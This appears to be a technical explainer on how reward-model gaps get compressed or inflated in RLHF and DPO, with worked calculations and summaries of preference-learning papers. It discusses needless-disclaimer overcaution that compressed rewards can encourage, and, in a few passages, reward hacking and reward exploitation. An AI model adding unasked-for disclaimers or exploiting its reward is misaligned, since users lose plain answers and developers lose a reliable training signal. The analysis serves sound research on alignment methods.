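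Part of the explanation is that the optimal gap rises steeply as the target nears 1, so variation between targets raises the average gap. Lin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed amount of softening, giving every pair the same target minimizes the average optimal gap. For example, softening two pairs by 2% and 6% gives optimal gaps of 3.89 and 2.75, which average 3.32, while softening both by 4% gives 3.18.

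That can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling keeps all the targets and still shrinks the gaps as much as uniform softening does. The loss is linear in the target, so its average over random shuffles equals the loss with uniform targets. A network that finds no pattern in the shuffled targets should therefore learn roughly the same gaps. Unshuffled targets apply most of the softening to pairs that look doubtful and little to clear ones.

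The study compares each model with one trained on hard labels, not with people's true preference strength. If the hard-label model's gaps were 20% too large, multiplying them by 0.83 would correct them. The researchers also didn't train any policies, so the study doesn't show how the smaller gaps would affect RLHF.

Regularisation, which penalises large scores or large weights to prevent overfitting, shrinks gaps even when labels are perfect. Suppose developers add $0.05\,\Delta^2$ to the loss for each comparison. The gap that minimises the loss then satisfies $p - \sigma(\Delta) = 0.1\,\Delta$, so the predicted win rate $\sigma(\Delta)$ is below the true rate $p$. A true gap of 1 becomes 0.68, and a true gap of 3 becomes 1.44. Stopping training early can have a similar effect, because the scores start close together and take time to spread apart.

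### Causes that make gaps too large

Regularisation is used because training on hard labels tends to make gaps too large. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows, from 0.018 at a gap of 4 to 0.0003 at a gap of 8, and never reaches a minimum. A network with enough capacity to memorise its training pairs can therefore widen the gaps without limit, even on pairs where people would choose the better-liked response only 73% of the time. In 27% of such pairs, the single label would favour the other response, and the network would widen the gap in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes predicted probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a penalty to limit the growth of the gaps.

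Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) raised this problem for DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. According to the summary in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they argue that DPO overfits to the comparisons and ignores the KL penalty when one response always or nearly always wins. A gap in DPO is β times a shift in log-odds, so an infinite gap requires an infinite shift for any positive β, and raising β doesn't keep the policy near the reference.

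*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that Azar and colleagues also argue that training a separate reward model has a regularising effect, which DPO loses. If preferences are deterministic, the true reward gap is infinite, so every finite reward model is under-confident. In that case, some compression of the gap keeps the training objective usable.

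Majority voting inflates gaps as well. Developers who collect several judgements per pair often keep only the majority's choice. If three people vote independently and each prefers a response with probability $p$, the majority prefers it with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. A true gap of 1 becomes 1.53, and a gap of 3 becomes about 5.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. They trained Bradley-Terry reward models on MultiPref, once on majority labels and once on every individual label. On test pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, the average predicted win probability was 79% with majority labels and 67% with all labels. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the model trained on majority labels still gave one response a 66% chance of winning, and a much larger public reward model gave it 76%.

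Their main finding was that reward models gave disputed pairs gaps "akin to" those of pairs on which people agreed, even after training on every annotator's label. If pooling worked as the formula suggests, the gaps for disputed pairs would have been much smaller. The researchers also trained models on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. With aggregated labels, the average gap was 1.57 for agreed pairs, 1.22 for disputed ones, and 1.34 for the most divisive pairs, where some annotators significantly preferred one response and others the opposite.

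Some of this similarity is unavoidable because only a few people judged each pair. A response that 80% of people prefer will win four out of four votes only 41% of the time, so the disputed group must contain many pairs with a clear favourite. The small number of judges doesn't explain why the most divisive pairs had larger gaps than disputed pairs in general. The models don't seem to separate contested preferences from widely shared ones, so their gaps can be too small where people agree and too large where they don't.

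Several causes can act on the same dataset and partly cancel out. Suppose raters make independent errors 10% of the time and developers keep the majority vote of three. The reward model then learns a true gap of 1 as 1.18, a gap of 3 as 2.91 and a gap of 6 as 3.51. It exaggerates weak preferences, gets moderate ones about right and compresses strong ones. Since a reward model may compress the gaps on all pairs, some or none, developers can't assume compression without measuring the gaps against held-out comparisons.

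## When all gaps shrink equally: the same as a stronger KL penalty

Of the two reward models compared earlier, the first scored three responses 4, 2 and 0, and the second scored them 1, 0.5 and 0. The second model's gaps are a quarter of the first's, so if the first is right, the second compresses them uniformly with c = 0.25. The RLHF objective has a closed-form solution, so we can calculate exactly how uniform compression changes the best achievable policy.

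### The optimal policy

For a single prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Moving the reward inside the logarithm of the KL term turns this into

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution but doesn't sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, fixes that and splits the objective into two parts:

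$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big), \qquad \pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The first part doesn't depend on π, so the objective is highest when the divergence in the second part is zero, which happens when π equals π*. Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from this solution.

The optimal policy thus multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to 1. For any two responses, this means

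$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1|x)}{\pi^*(y_2|x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2|x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The last term, the reward gap divided by β, is the optimisation pressure on the pair. The starting odds also matter. If the reference policy produces one response a million times less often than another, the pressure towards the rarer one must reach 13.8 before the fine-tuned model produces both equally often.

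### Shrinking the gaps or raising β

If a reward model multiplies every true gap by c, the pressure on each pair becomes c times the true gap divided by β, which equals the true gap divided by β/c. The optimal policy is therefore the same as with correct gaps and a KL coefficient of β/c. With c = 0.67, for example, a β of 0.1 acts like a β of 0.15.

In this example, the reference policy writes each of two responses half the time, and the true gap between them is 2. The KL divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

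| Reward gap used in training | β | Pressure | Share of the better response | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 1 (c = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 1 (c = 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.33 |

Halving the gap lowers the probability of the better response from 88% to 73%, and halving β as well restores it to 88%. On the true objective, with a gap of 2 and a β of 1, the 88% policy scores 0.43 above the reference and the 73% policy scores 0.35 above it. The policy trained with the halved gap therefore still achieves about four fifths of the possible gain.

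The effect of compression depends on how strong the pressure was to begin with. With a β of 0.1, the true gap gives a pressure of 20 and the halved gap gives 10, and either makes the policy choose the better response more than 99.99% of the time. Compression matters more when the pressure is only a few units, or when the reference policy rarely writes the better response. For the three responses scored 4, 2 and 0, with a β of 1 and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the top response 87% of the probability. Compressing the gaps with c = 0.25 reduces that to 51%.

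### What happens to a particular behaviour

Developers usually care about traits of the responses, such as length or how often the model refuses a request. Let $b(y)$ measure some trait of a response, and let $\kappa = c/\beta$ be the pressure per point of true reward. Raising κ changes each response's probability at the rate $\pi_\kappa(y)\big(r(y) - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$, where $r$ is the true reward. Multiplying by $b(y)$ and adding up gives

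$$\frac{d}{d\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\kappa}[b] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\kappa}(b,\, r)$$

The trait becomes more common as long as it covaries positively with the reward among the policy's current responses. If $b$ is the reward itself, this covariance is the reward variance, which is never negative, so more pressure never lowers the expected reward. Other traits can rise and then fall as pressure increases, because their covariance with the reward can turn negative.

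Suppose the answers to a factual question come in three kinds: wrong (score 0), right but with a needless disclaimer (score 2), and plainly right (score 3). The reference policy produces them 60%, 39% and 1% of the time. As κ rises from 0, answers with disclaimers at first become more common because they score above average. Once the average score passes 2, they become less common as plain answers replace them. At κ = 2, 82% of answers carry a disclaimer, but at κ = 5 only 21% do. With a calibrated reward model, setting β to 0.2 gives κ = 5. With c = 0.4, the same β gives κ = 2, and users see about four times as many disclaimers, although the reward model still scores the plain answer highest.

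Compression can therefore make a trait more or less common. But all of these policies lie on a single path that starts at the reference policy, and a smaller c only moves the optimum closer to the start of that path. Correct gaps with a larger β would produce the same optimal policy as uniformly compressed gaps.

### A simulation with scaled rewards

Kim and Barke (2026) ran a small simulation of this equivalence in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper about reasoning training in which hints help a model find correct solutions more often. In the simplest case, training that doesn't account for the effect of the hints multiplies the reward by a constant α and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. An α below 1 has the same effect as shrinking all reward gaps by the same factor.

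Their policy had only 120 parameters and wrote sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earned a reward of 1 if it began with 000, 0.5 if it began with 11, and 0 otherwise. The KL coefficient was 0.4. They tried values of α from 1/16 to 64 and divided the learning rate by α, so the reward's contribution to each update stayed at the same scale and only the relative weight of the penalty changed. They calculated every gradient exactly, so there was no sampling noise.

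With α below 1, training levelled off at a much lower reward. With α above 1, the original objective (the unscaled reward minus the original penalty) peaked near step 70 and then fell, while the scaled objective kept rising. A developer who watched only the scaled objective would have missed the decline. Kim and Barke add that the runs with α above 1 reached a higher raw reward, which some developers might think worth the extra divergence.

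The exact solution gives the optimum for each setting, though 400 updates may not have reached it:

| Reward multiplied by | Expected reward at the optimum | Original objective at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1/16 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1/4 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.99 | −0.28 |

In this task, shrinking the reward to a quarter of its size loses most of the possible improvement, and quadrupling it leaves the policy worse than before training by the original standard. Both errors change the balance between the reward and the KL penalty. Adjusting the KL coefficient can restore that balance, but Kim and Barke point out that adjusting the learning rate can't.

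### If developers tune β

Shrinking every gap equally leads to a worse policy only if developers keep the same β, and many search for the best value instead. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) did so in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one set of RLHF experiments, on general instructions, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.15 for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, and 0.1 worked best. If their reward model had halved every gap, 0.05 should have worked best instead. They also tried 0.05, so they would have ended up with much the same policy without noticing the compression.

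Stopping at a chosen KL divergence has the same effect. Divergence grows with pressure along the path of optimal policies, so each value of divergence corresponds to one policy. In the two-response example, a policy that has moved 0.33 nats towards the better response writes it 88% of the time, whatever the reward model's scale.

Compression does more harm when developers take β from a published recipe or keep it after replacing the reward model. β is measured in points of reward per nat, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. For example, Lin and colleagues found that uniform label smoothing shrank the average gap to 0.83 of its former size. If a developer switched to such a reward model and left β at 0.05, the penalty would act, on average, as if β had been raised to 0.06.

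### If training stops before the optimum

Bai and colleagues reported that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident, and they used a β of 0.001. If c had been 0.8, the penalty would have acted like one of 0.00125. This would hardly matter at the optimum, because even a gap of 0.1 gives a pressure of 100 with the correct scores and 80 with the compressed ones. A regularity in their training curves also suggests that their runs ended long before reaching the optimum.

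They trained policies with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. For much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Their explanation is that, for a small change in the policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, while the reward grows in direct proportion to it. The optimal policies follow the same rule. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of the reference policy's responses, then for small changes

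$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r] \;\approx\; s\,\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

In the two-response example with halved gaps, $s$ is 0.5 on the compressed scale, and the formula predicts a gain of 0.24 for a divergence of 0.11 nats. The exact gain is 0.23.

If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed, the formula is exact for the optimal policies at any divergence. The straight line can therefore appear even when the policy has changed a lot, though Bai and colleagues took it as a sign that most of RLHF training involves only small changes.

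The line also shows how much reward each further nat added. At the optimum, one more nat adds exactly β points of reward, since otherwise moving further or moving back would improve the objective. If a run gained only one point of reward over its first 100 nats and followed a square-root curve, the next nat would add about 0.005 points. That is five times a β of 0.001, so the run wouldn't reach its optimum until 2,500 nats. For a run that gained more, the optimum would be even further away. Since the divergence in these runs was typically below 100 nats, the penalty can't have limited the policy much, and neither could a slightly stronger one. Any effect of the under-confidence on these policies must have come through the size of the training updates, which depends on how the training procedure scales rewards.

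Compression multiplies $s$ by c, which flattens the line even though the policy at each divergence is just as good as before. A steeper line under one reward model than under another therefore doesn't prove that training went better. Bai and colleagues suggested using the slope from a small policy to predict the reward of a larger one. They based this on roughly parallel curves from policies that all used the same reward models, so this problem didn't arise.

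### Equal optima, different training paths

Even when two training setups have the same optimum, they can produce different policies. Ackermann and colleagues give an example with reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy at regular intervals. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $i$ rounds, the policy is the optimum for the original reference policy and a coefficient of β/i. In the two-response example with halved gaps, the first round takes the better response from 50% to 73% and the second takes it to 88%, so in theory a single reset makes up for a c of 0.5.

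To test whether resets are just an indirect way of lowering β, the researchers trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. They used a large public reward model as a stand-in for true preferences. It labelled the comparisons used to train a second reward model, which provided the reward during RL, and it scored the policies' summaries. For a policy with one billion parameters, resets scored higher on the large model than every fixed β the researchers tried. The table below shows how often the large model scored each policy's summaries above the reference summaries in the dataset.

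| Policy | GRPO with a fixed β | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

They also tried keeping the original reference policy and lowering β to β/i in round $i$, which gives each round the same optimum as resets do. This worked better than a constant β but not as well as resets. They attribute the advantage of resets to long rounds, which let the policy settle where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. The next round starts from that region, and its new penalty keeps the policy close to it, whereas the penalty with a scheduled β is still measured from the original model. In one run they tracked, the learned reward model's predictions also agreed better with the large model's preferences as the policy settled.

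It would be a mistake to conclude that uniform compression and a larger β also part ways like this. With compressed rewards, the objective is

$$c\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}} = c\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

which is c times the objective with correct gaps and the larger coefficient. At every step, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Adam, the optimiser that Ackermann and colleagues used, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which removes most of that difference too. The training paths should therefore be nearly the same, unless the procedure normalises the scores before it applies the penalty, in which case c cancels out of the reward and β keeps its original strength.

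### Best-of-N sampling and the argument that order is enough

Compression doesn't affect best-of-N sampling. In the two-response example, drawing three responses and keeping the highest-scoring one returns the better response 87.5% of the time, because it fails only when all three draws are the worse one. This is true whether the gap is 2 or 0.01, so the method favors the better response just as strongly when people barely prefer it. With a gap of 0.01 and a β of 1, the optimal policy would write the better response only 50.25% of the time.

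Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to find good ones. They say it is enough to learn the true reward up to any order-preserving transformation, which may change the predicted win probabilities but "won't affect optimization results". They compare reward models to neural classifiers, which people use for their accuracy despite their over-confidence. They therefore propose a simpler reward model, a classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison.

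The argument makes sense for the uses that Sun and colleagues name, sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits (problems in which an agent picks one action for each situation), because the best choice is the top-scoring one, however large its lead. The argument fails for RL with a KL penalty, where the objective weighs reward against the penalty and the optimal policy therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores. In the two-response example, halving both scores preserves their order but lowers the optimal policy's probability of giving the higher-scoring response from 88% to 73%. As β approaches zero, the penalty disappears and the optimum again depends only on which response scores highest. With a coefficient as small as that of Bai and colleagues, the order of the scores is nearly enough to determine the optimum.

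### The equivalent in DPO

DPO has no separate reward scores to compress, but the labels can still understate preference strength. Its loss for each pair depends on β times the log-ratio gap, which is how much the policy has raised the log-odds of the winning response over the losing one relative to the reference. If the labels imply a reward gap c times the true one, the target log-ratio gap is c/β times the true reward gap. Correct labels would give the same target with a coefficient of β/c, as in RL.

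With 10% label smoothing, the chosen response has a target win probability of 0.9, so the loss is lowest when the log-ratio gap is ln 9/β, or about 2.20/β.

| β | Target log-ratio gap | Factor by which the odds of the winning response rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 81 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 3.5 billion |

With a β of 0.1, even heavily smoothed labels imply a very large target shift. The target is 2.94/β for 5% smoothing and 2.20/β for 10%, so going from 5% to 10% has the same effect on the target as raising β by about a third.

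We can infer less about the final policy from this equivalence in DPO than in RL. The DPO target fixes only the difference between the log-ratios of two responses, and Ackermann and colleagues note that DPO often lowers the probability of both. Two policies with the same log-ratio gap on every training pair can therefore produce quite different responses, depending on which other responses gained the lost probability.

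### If the gaps don't shrink equally

Everything so far assumes a single compression factor, but few causes of compression shrink every gap by the same factor. Forced choices can do this. In the earlier example with Davidson's model of ties, they halved every gap, so halving β would correct them all.

Random label errors shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. With 10% errors, and with each pair fitted separately, a true gap of 1 becomes 0.78 and a true gap of 6 becomes 2.18. If the intended β is 1, lowering it to 0.36 restores the correct pressure on the pair with the larger gap but raises the pressure on the other pair from the intended 1 to about 2.1. If the reference policy produces the two responses in that other pair equally often, the optimal policy will produce the slightly better one 90% of the time instead of 73%.

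## When some gaps shrink more than others

Changing β scales the effect of every reward gap by the same factor, so no single β can correct for gaps that have shrunk by different factors. When all gaps shrink by the same factor, the optimal policy is the one the original rewards would produce at a higher β, but uneven shrinkage leads to a policy that those rewards would not produce at any β.

### Between helpfulness and harmlessness

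Suppose response A is 1 point more helpful than response B but 2 points less harmless, so B's total reward should be 1 point higher. If the reward model scores helpfulness correctly but multiplies harmlessness gaps by 0.4, A gains 1 point for helpfulness, loses 0.8 for harmlessness and ends up 0.2 points ahead. The table shows how often the optimal policy writes A if the reference policy writes both responses equally often.

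| β | Correct gaps | Harmlessness gaps multiplied by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 73% |
| 0.05 | almost never | 98% |

More optimization pressure makes A rarer when the gaps are correct, but more common when they are compressed. If developers can adjust only β, their best option for this pair is to raise it until training has almost no effect, which leaves A at 50%.

For this pair, the order reverses once the factor for harmlessness falls below half the factor for helpfulness. An accuracy test can miss the problem, because the model still ranks two responses correctly if they differ in only one of the two qualities. The error shows up only on pairs where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and a test set may contain few of them.

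Label errors could produce a factor this small. If raters recorded the wrong choice in a quarter of harmlessness comparisons and made no mistakes about helpfulness, a harmlessness gap of 2 would become 0.8. We don't know whether anything like this happens in practice. Bai and colleagues found slight under-confidence only with mixed training data. This is equally consistent with a model that shrinks only harmlessness gaps and one that shrinks every gap a little. Fitting a separate calibration slope for each kind of comparison would help distinguish the two.

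Even if both slopes were perfect, the crowdworkers' judgments wouldn't show how much helpfulness makes up for a given harm, because they judged helpfulness in one set of conversations and harmfulness in another. The example assumes that a point of log-odds is worth the same on both tasks.

Developers can instead train one reward model per quality, correct each model's scale separately, and add the scores. They still have to choose the weights, and *InfAlign* warns that a policy trained on a weighted sum may learn to exploit whichever reward dominates.

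### Between small gaps and large ones

Random label errors shrink large gaps more than small ones, and at an error rate of 10% they cap the learned gap for a pair at about 2.20. (A log-sigmoid transformation of the scores also shrinks some gaps more than others, but developers apply it on purpose.)

Suppose a policy could pick up the habit of answering medical questions directly, without asking about the user's other medicines. On 95% of prompts this improves the response by 0.5, because the question would have been a nuisance. On the other 5% the answer is dangerous, and the habit makes the response worse by 12. The average effect is

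$$0.95 \times 0.5 - 0.05 \times 12 = -0.125$$

so the policy shouldn't adopt the habit everywhere. If the reward model caps the loss at 2.20, the average becomes $0.475 - 0.11$, or about +0.37. Label errors would also shrink the gain from 0.5 to 0.40, but the average would still be positive, at +0.27.

The cap does little damage if the policy can distinguish dangerous prompts from safe ones. The policy can then adopt the habit on the safe prompts and avoid it on the dangerous ones, where even the capped loss is large. With a β of 0.2, the cap reduces the pressure against the habit on the dangerous prompts from 60 to 11, which is still enough to make the habit vanish there.

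If the policy can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, it has to use the habit at the same rate on both. Let $q$ be that rate, which starts at one half. The policy then maximises $q$ times the average gap, minus the KL penalty, so the log-odds of the habit at the optimum are the average gap divided by β. With a β of 0.2, the policy uses the habit 35% of the time under the correct gaps and 86% of the time under the capped gaps. Lowering β to 0.05 changes these rates to 8% and 99.9%.

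The order of the responses doesn't determine whether the habit is worth having. The capped model and the correct one both score the direct answer higher on the same 95% of prompts and the cautious answer higher on the other 5%, so both have perfect accuracy. Sun and colleagues' argument that order is enough doesn't apply here, because the policy can't pick the best response to each prompt separately.

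*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same difficulty with a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. If people only slightly prefer the good result to the mediocre one, the safe action may be better, but a strong preference could justify the risk. They agree that the order of preferences is enough to find the best policy when outcomes are certain.

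The reward model also underestimates the loss if it can't tell the prompts apart, even when the labels contain no errors. In the medical example, people choose the direct answer 62% of the time on safe prompts and almost never on dangerous ones. Over all prompts, they choose it 59% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of +0.37. The label for a dangerous prompt records only one lost comparison, however bad the answer was.

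*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) analyses this effect for any "hidden context", meaning information that affects people's preferences but that the reward model doesn't receive. It shows that preference learning then behaves like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank. If $u(a,z)$ is the utility of option $a$ in context $z$, both rules can be written as

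$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[g_z(u(a,z))\big]$$

For expected utility, $g_z$ leaves the utility unchanged. For the Borda count, $g_z$ replaces it with the share of options in that context with lower utility. This share stays between 0 and 1, so extreme utilities count for too little. In the paper's example, preference learning gives too little weight to a minority of low-income students who care a lot about information on Pell Grants, a form of US student aid.

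Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, offer some evidence on how often language models can't tell such prompts apart. They studied backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries again. They had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics and reasoning problems, and it labeled the vast majority useless. They take this to mean that R1 can't tell when it needs to backtrack and so does it habitually. This reverses the medical example, since the habit does slight harm on most problems but corrects the answer on a few.

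They then chose 50 questions and, for each, two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of pairs. Because both answers were correct, the test measured only the drawbacks of backtracking and left out problems where backtracking leads to a right answer instead of a wrong one. The result therefore shows that comparisons can count against a habit on most prompts, but it doesn't show that the habit is worth keeping overall.

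### Between prompts

A policy that can tell every prompt apart still goes wrong if the scale of the scores varies between prompts. Suppose two prompts each have two responses that the reference policy writes equally often, with a true gap of 2. The reward model gets the gap right on the first prompt but shrinks it to 0.5 on the second. With a β of 1, the policy writes the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 62% on the second. Lowering β to 0.25 raises the 62% to the intended 88%, but it also raises the first prompt's 88% to 99.97%, so the policy almost always writes the same response to that prompt.

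*InfAlign* also found that, in a ten-prompt test of a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, scores rose with rank more unevenly for some prompts than for others. True quality may vary in the same way, so this doesn't prove that the reward model made an error.

Their remedy is to replace each score with a rank. For each training prompt, they sample 100 responses from the reference policy and give a new response the share of these that it beats, counting a tie as half a win:

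$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,z) < r(x,y)\big) + \tfrac12\,P\big(r(x,z) = r(x,y)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)$$

They call this the calibrated reward, although it doesn't involve matching predicted win rates to observed ones. Distorting the original scores doesn't change $C$ as long as the order within each prompt stays the same, even if the distortion varies by prompt or by size of gap. The estimate is fairly rough. With 100 samples, the paper's error bound puts it within about 0.14 of the true share, with 95% probability.

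Ranking also removes true differences in strength. If the responses to one prompt range from useless to excellent and those to another differ only in punctuation, the ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 on both. Ranks therefore don't help with the medical example. If the reference policy writes direct and cautious answers equally often, the better kind averages 0.75 on every prompt and the worse kind averages 0.25. Direct answers score 0.5 higher than cautious ones on 95% of prompts and 0.5 lower on the rest, for an average advantage of 0.45, so the dangerous habit still earns more reward.

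The researchers tested how the ranks affected trained policies by running PPO with values of β from 0.01 to 0.09. They used a larger reward model to measure how often each policy's responses beat the reference policy's. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, policies trained on ranks won more often at a given KL divergence than policies trained on raw scores or with several other methods. On summaries of Reddit posts, they did about as well as the best alternative.

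Win rate favours this method because it counts a narrow win as much as a wide one, and the paper proves that using $C$ as the reward gives the best possible win rate for a given KL penalty. A second comparison, on the helpfulness task, is more informative because it uses the judge's average score, which depends on the size of the gaps. The policies trained on ranks also scored higher on this measure, so evening out the prompts seems to have done more good than harm on this task. But the judge was also a reward model, which matched human choices about 77% of the time and may have had uneven gaps too.

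The paper's headline gains of 3 to 8% come from a different setting, in which the policy generates several responses and a reward model picks the best one, or the worst one to imitate an attacker. The researchers also passed the ranks through an exponential function in those runs, so we can't attribute the gains to the ranks alone.

They suggest that calibration helps partly because it makes the reward harder to exploit. In a separate test, they added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data and to the rejected responses in the test data. Accuracy fell less for calibrated reward models than for uncalibrated ones. This is puzzling because ranking the responses to a prompt shouldn't change which of two responses scores higher. The researchers also didn't train policies on the altered data.

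### A shift in raters' preferences on some topics

Gaps can also be wrong on one group of prompts because raters judge those prompts differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material could change raters' preferences while they work. They suspect that strained raters favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If so, the effect should be strongest on prompts about crisis or loss and close to zero on neutral questions.

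The same calculation applies to any such shift, whatever its cause. Suppose a fifth of the labels come from raters in a strained state, which raises their chance of choosing the validating response by 15 percentage points. If people were otherwise evenly split, the overall win rate rises from 50% to 53%, and the learned gap rises from 0 to about 0.12. At the optimum, the odds of the validating response rise by a factor of $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is 1.8 for a β of 0.2 and 11 for a β of 0.05.

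A 3-point shift in the labels changes the reward gap more when the original preference is strong. If people would prefer a more measured response 95% of the time and the shift lowers this to 92%, the gap shrinks from 2.94 to 2.44, about four times the change that the same shift causes near an even split. The same shift can therefore create a small preference on one pair and shrink a large one on another.

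Collecting more labels doesn't remove the shift, because the errors are all in the same direction. If raters share working conditions, the shift is also hard to detect. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the data are about as informative as data from 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has measured the effect in real RLHF systems, and most of their evidence on strain comes from content moderation, not from people who compare responses. Their paper shows how a small shift could grow during training, but doesn't show that this happens.

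### Can comparisons identify the best policy?

In the medical example, the right policy depends on whether the harm on a few prompts outweighs a small benefit on many. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers can't settle such questions with comparisons, however many they collect. They prove that no algorithm given only comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

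The proof needs only two models and two prompts. One model gives the better response to a medical prompt, say, and the other to a prompt about style. Two developers agree on which responses are better, but one cares more about the medical prompt and the other about style, so they prefer different models. Since they agree on every comparison, they produce the same dataset. An algorithm trained on it must choose the same model for both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less.

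This requires the developer's preferences between models to be consistent enough that a model's value is the sum, over prompts, of its expected rewards. There must also be a trade-off between the prompts, because if a model could give the better response on both, the developers would agree on it and the order would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum assume that the only available models are those that the network can represent and that stay close to the pre-trained one. Finally, each developer must always choose the better response, without randomness.

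As evidence that trade-offs occur in practice, they tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but on 27% of the prompts it ended higher than it began. Trade-offs could cause this, but so could label noise. If a policy learns what most people prefer, its loss will rise on examples where the rater chose the less popular response.

The standard reply is to dispute the last premise. If people's choices are noisy in the way that Bradley-Terry assumes, the two developers produce different data. The one who cares little about style might choose the better-styled response 60% of the time and the other 95%, and these frequencies reveal the size of each gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a general version of this: with unlimited data and this kind of noise, comparisons determine how much better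 one option is than another, while noiseless comparisons determine only the order. According to the paper, the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Whitfill and Slocum object that how often people prefer one response to another doesn't measure how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. Both pairs get a win rate close to 100% and therefore similar reward gaps, although the medical error matters far more. The objection applies even to a perfectly calibrated reward model, because its gaps reflect only how consistently people choose.

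They also point out that most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, but this objection is weaker because a reward model can pool evidence from similar pairs.

Zhao and colleagues add that one would have to know how noise relates to preference strength, and that for some plausible relationships even knowing this doesn't help. Suppose the chance of choosing a response is its utility divided by the sum of both utilities. Then the better response is chosen two times in three whether the pair is worth 0.01 and 0.02 or 0.4 and 0.8. One can learn the ratio on each prompt from the data, but not whether the prompt matters. They prove that under this rule, for any training algorithm, there are cases where the best available model is better than the one the algorithm produces by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies the pre-trained model can use. This is a worst-case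 result, and it assumes the model can't match every query with its ideal strategy.

Changing β corrects the reward gaps only if raters are equally noisy on all prompts, because then any error developers make in estimating the noise throws every gap off by the same factor. If raters are noisier on medical prompts than on style, the medical gaps shrink more, and the reward model undervalues medical improvements relative to stylistic ones.

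Whitfill and Slocum tried to check the noise assumption by asking five people about each of more than 25,000 pairs how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. The amounts clustered more tightly around the centre than they would in a logistic distribution, which the researchers count as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. But that model describes how repeated judgements of one pair vary, and it allows preference strength to have any distribution across pairs.

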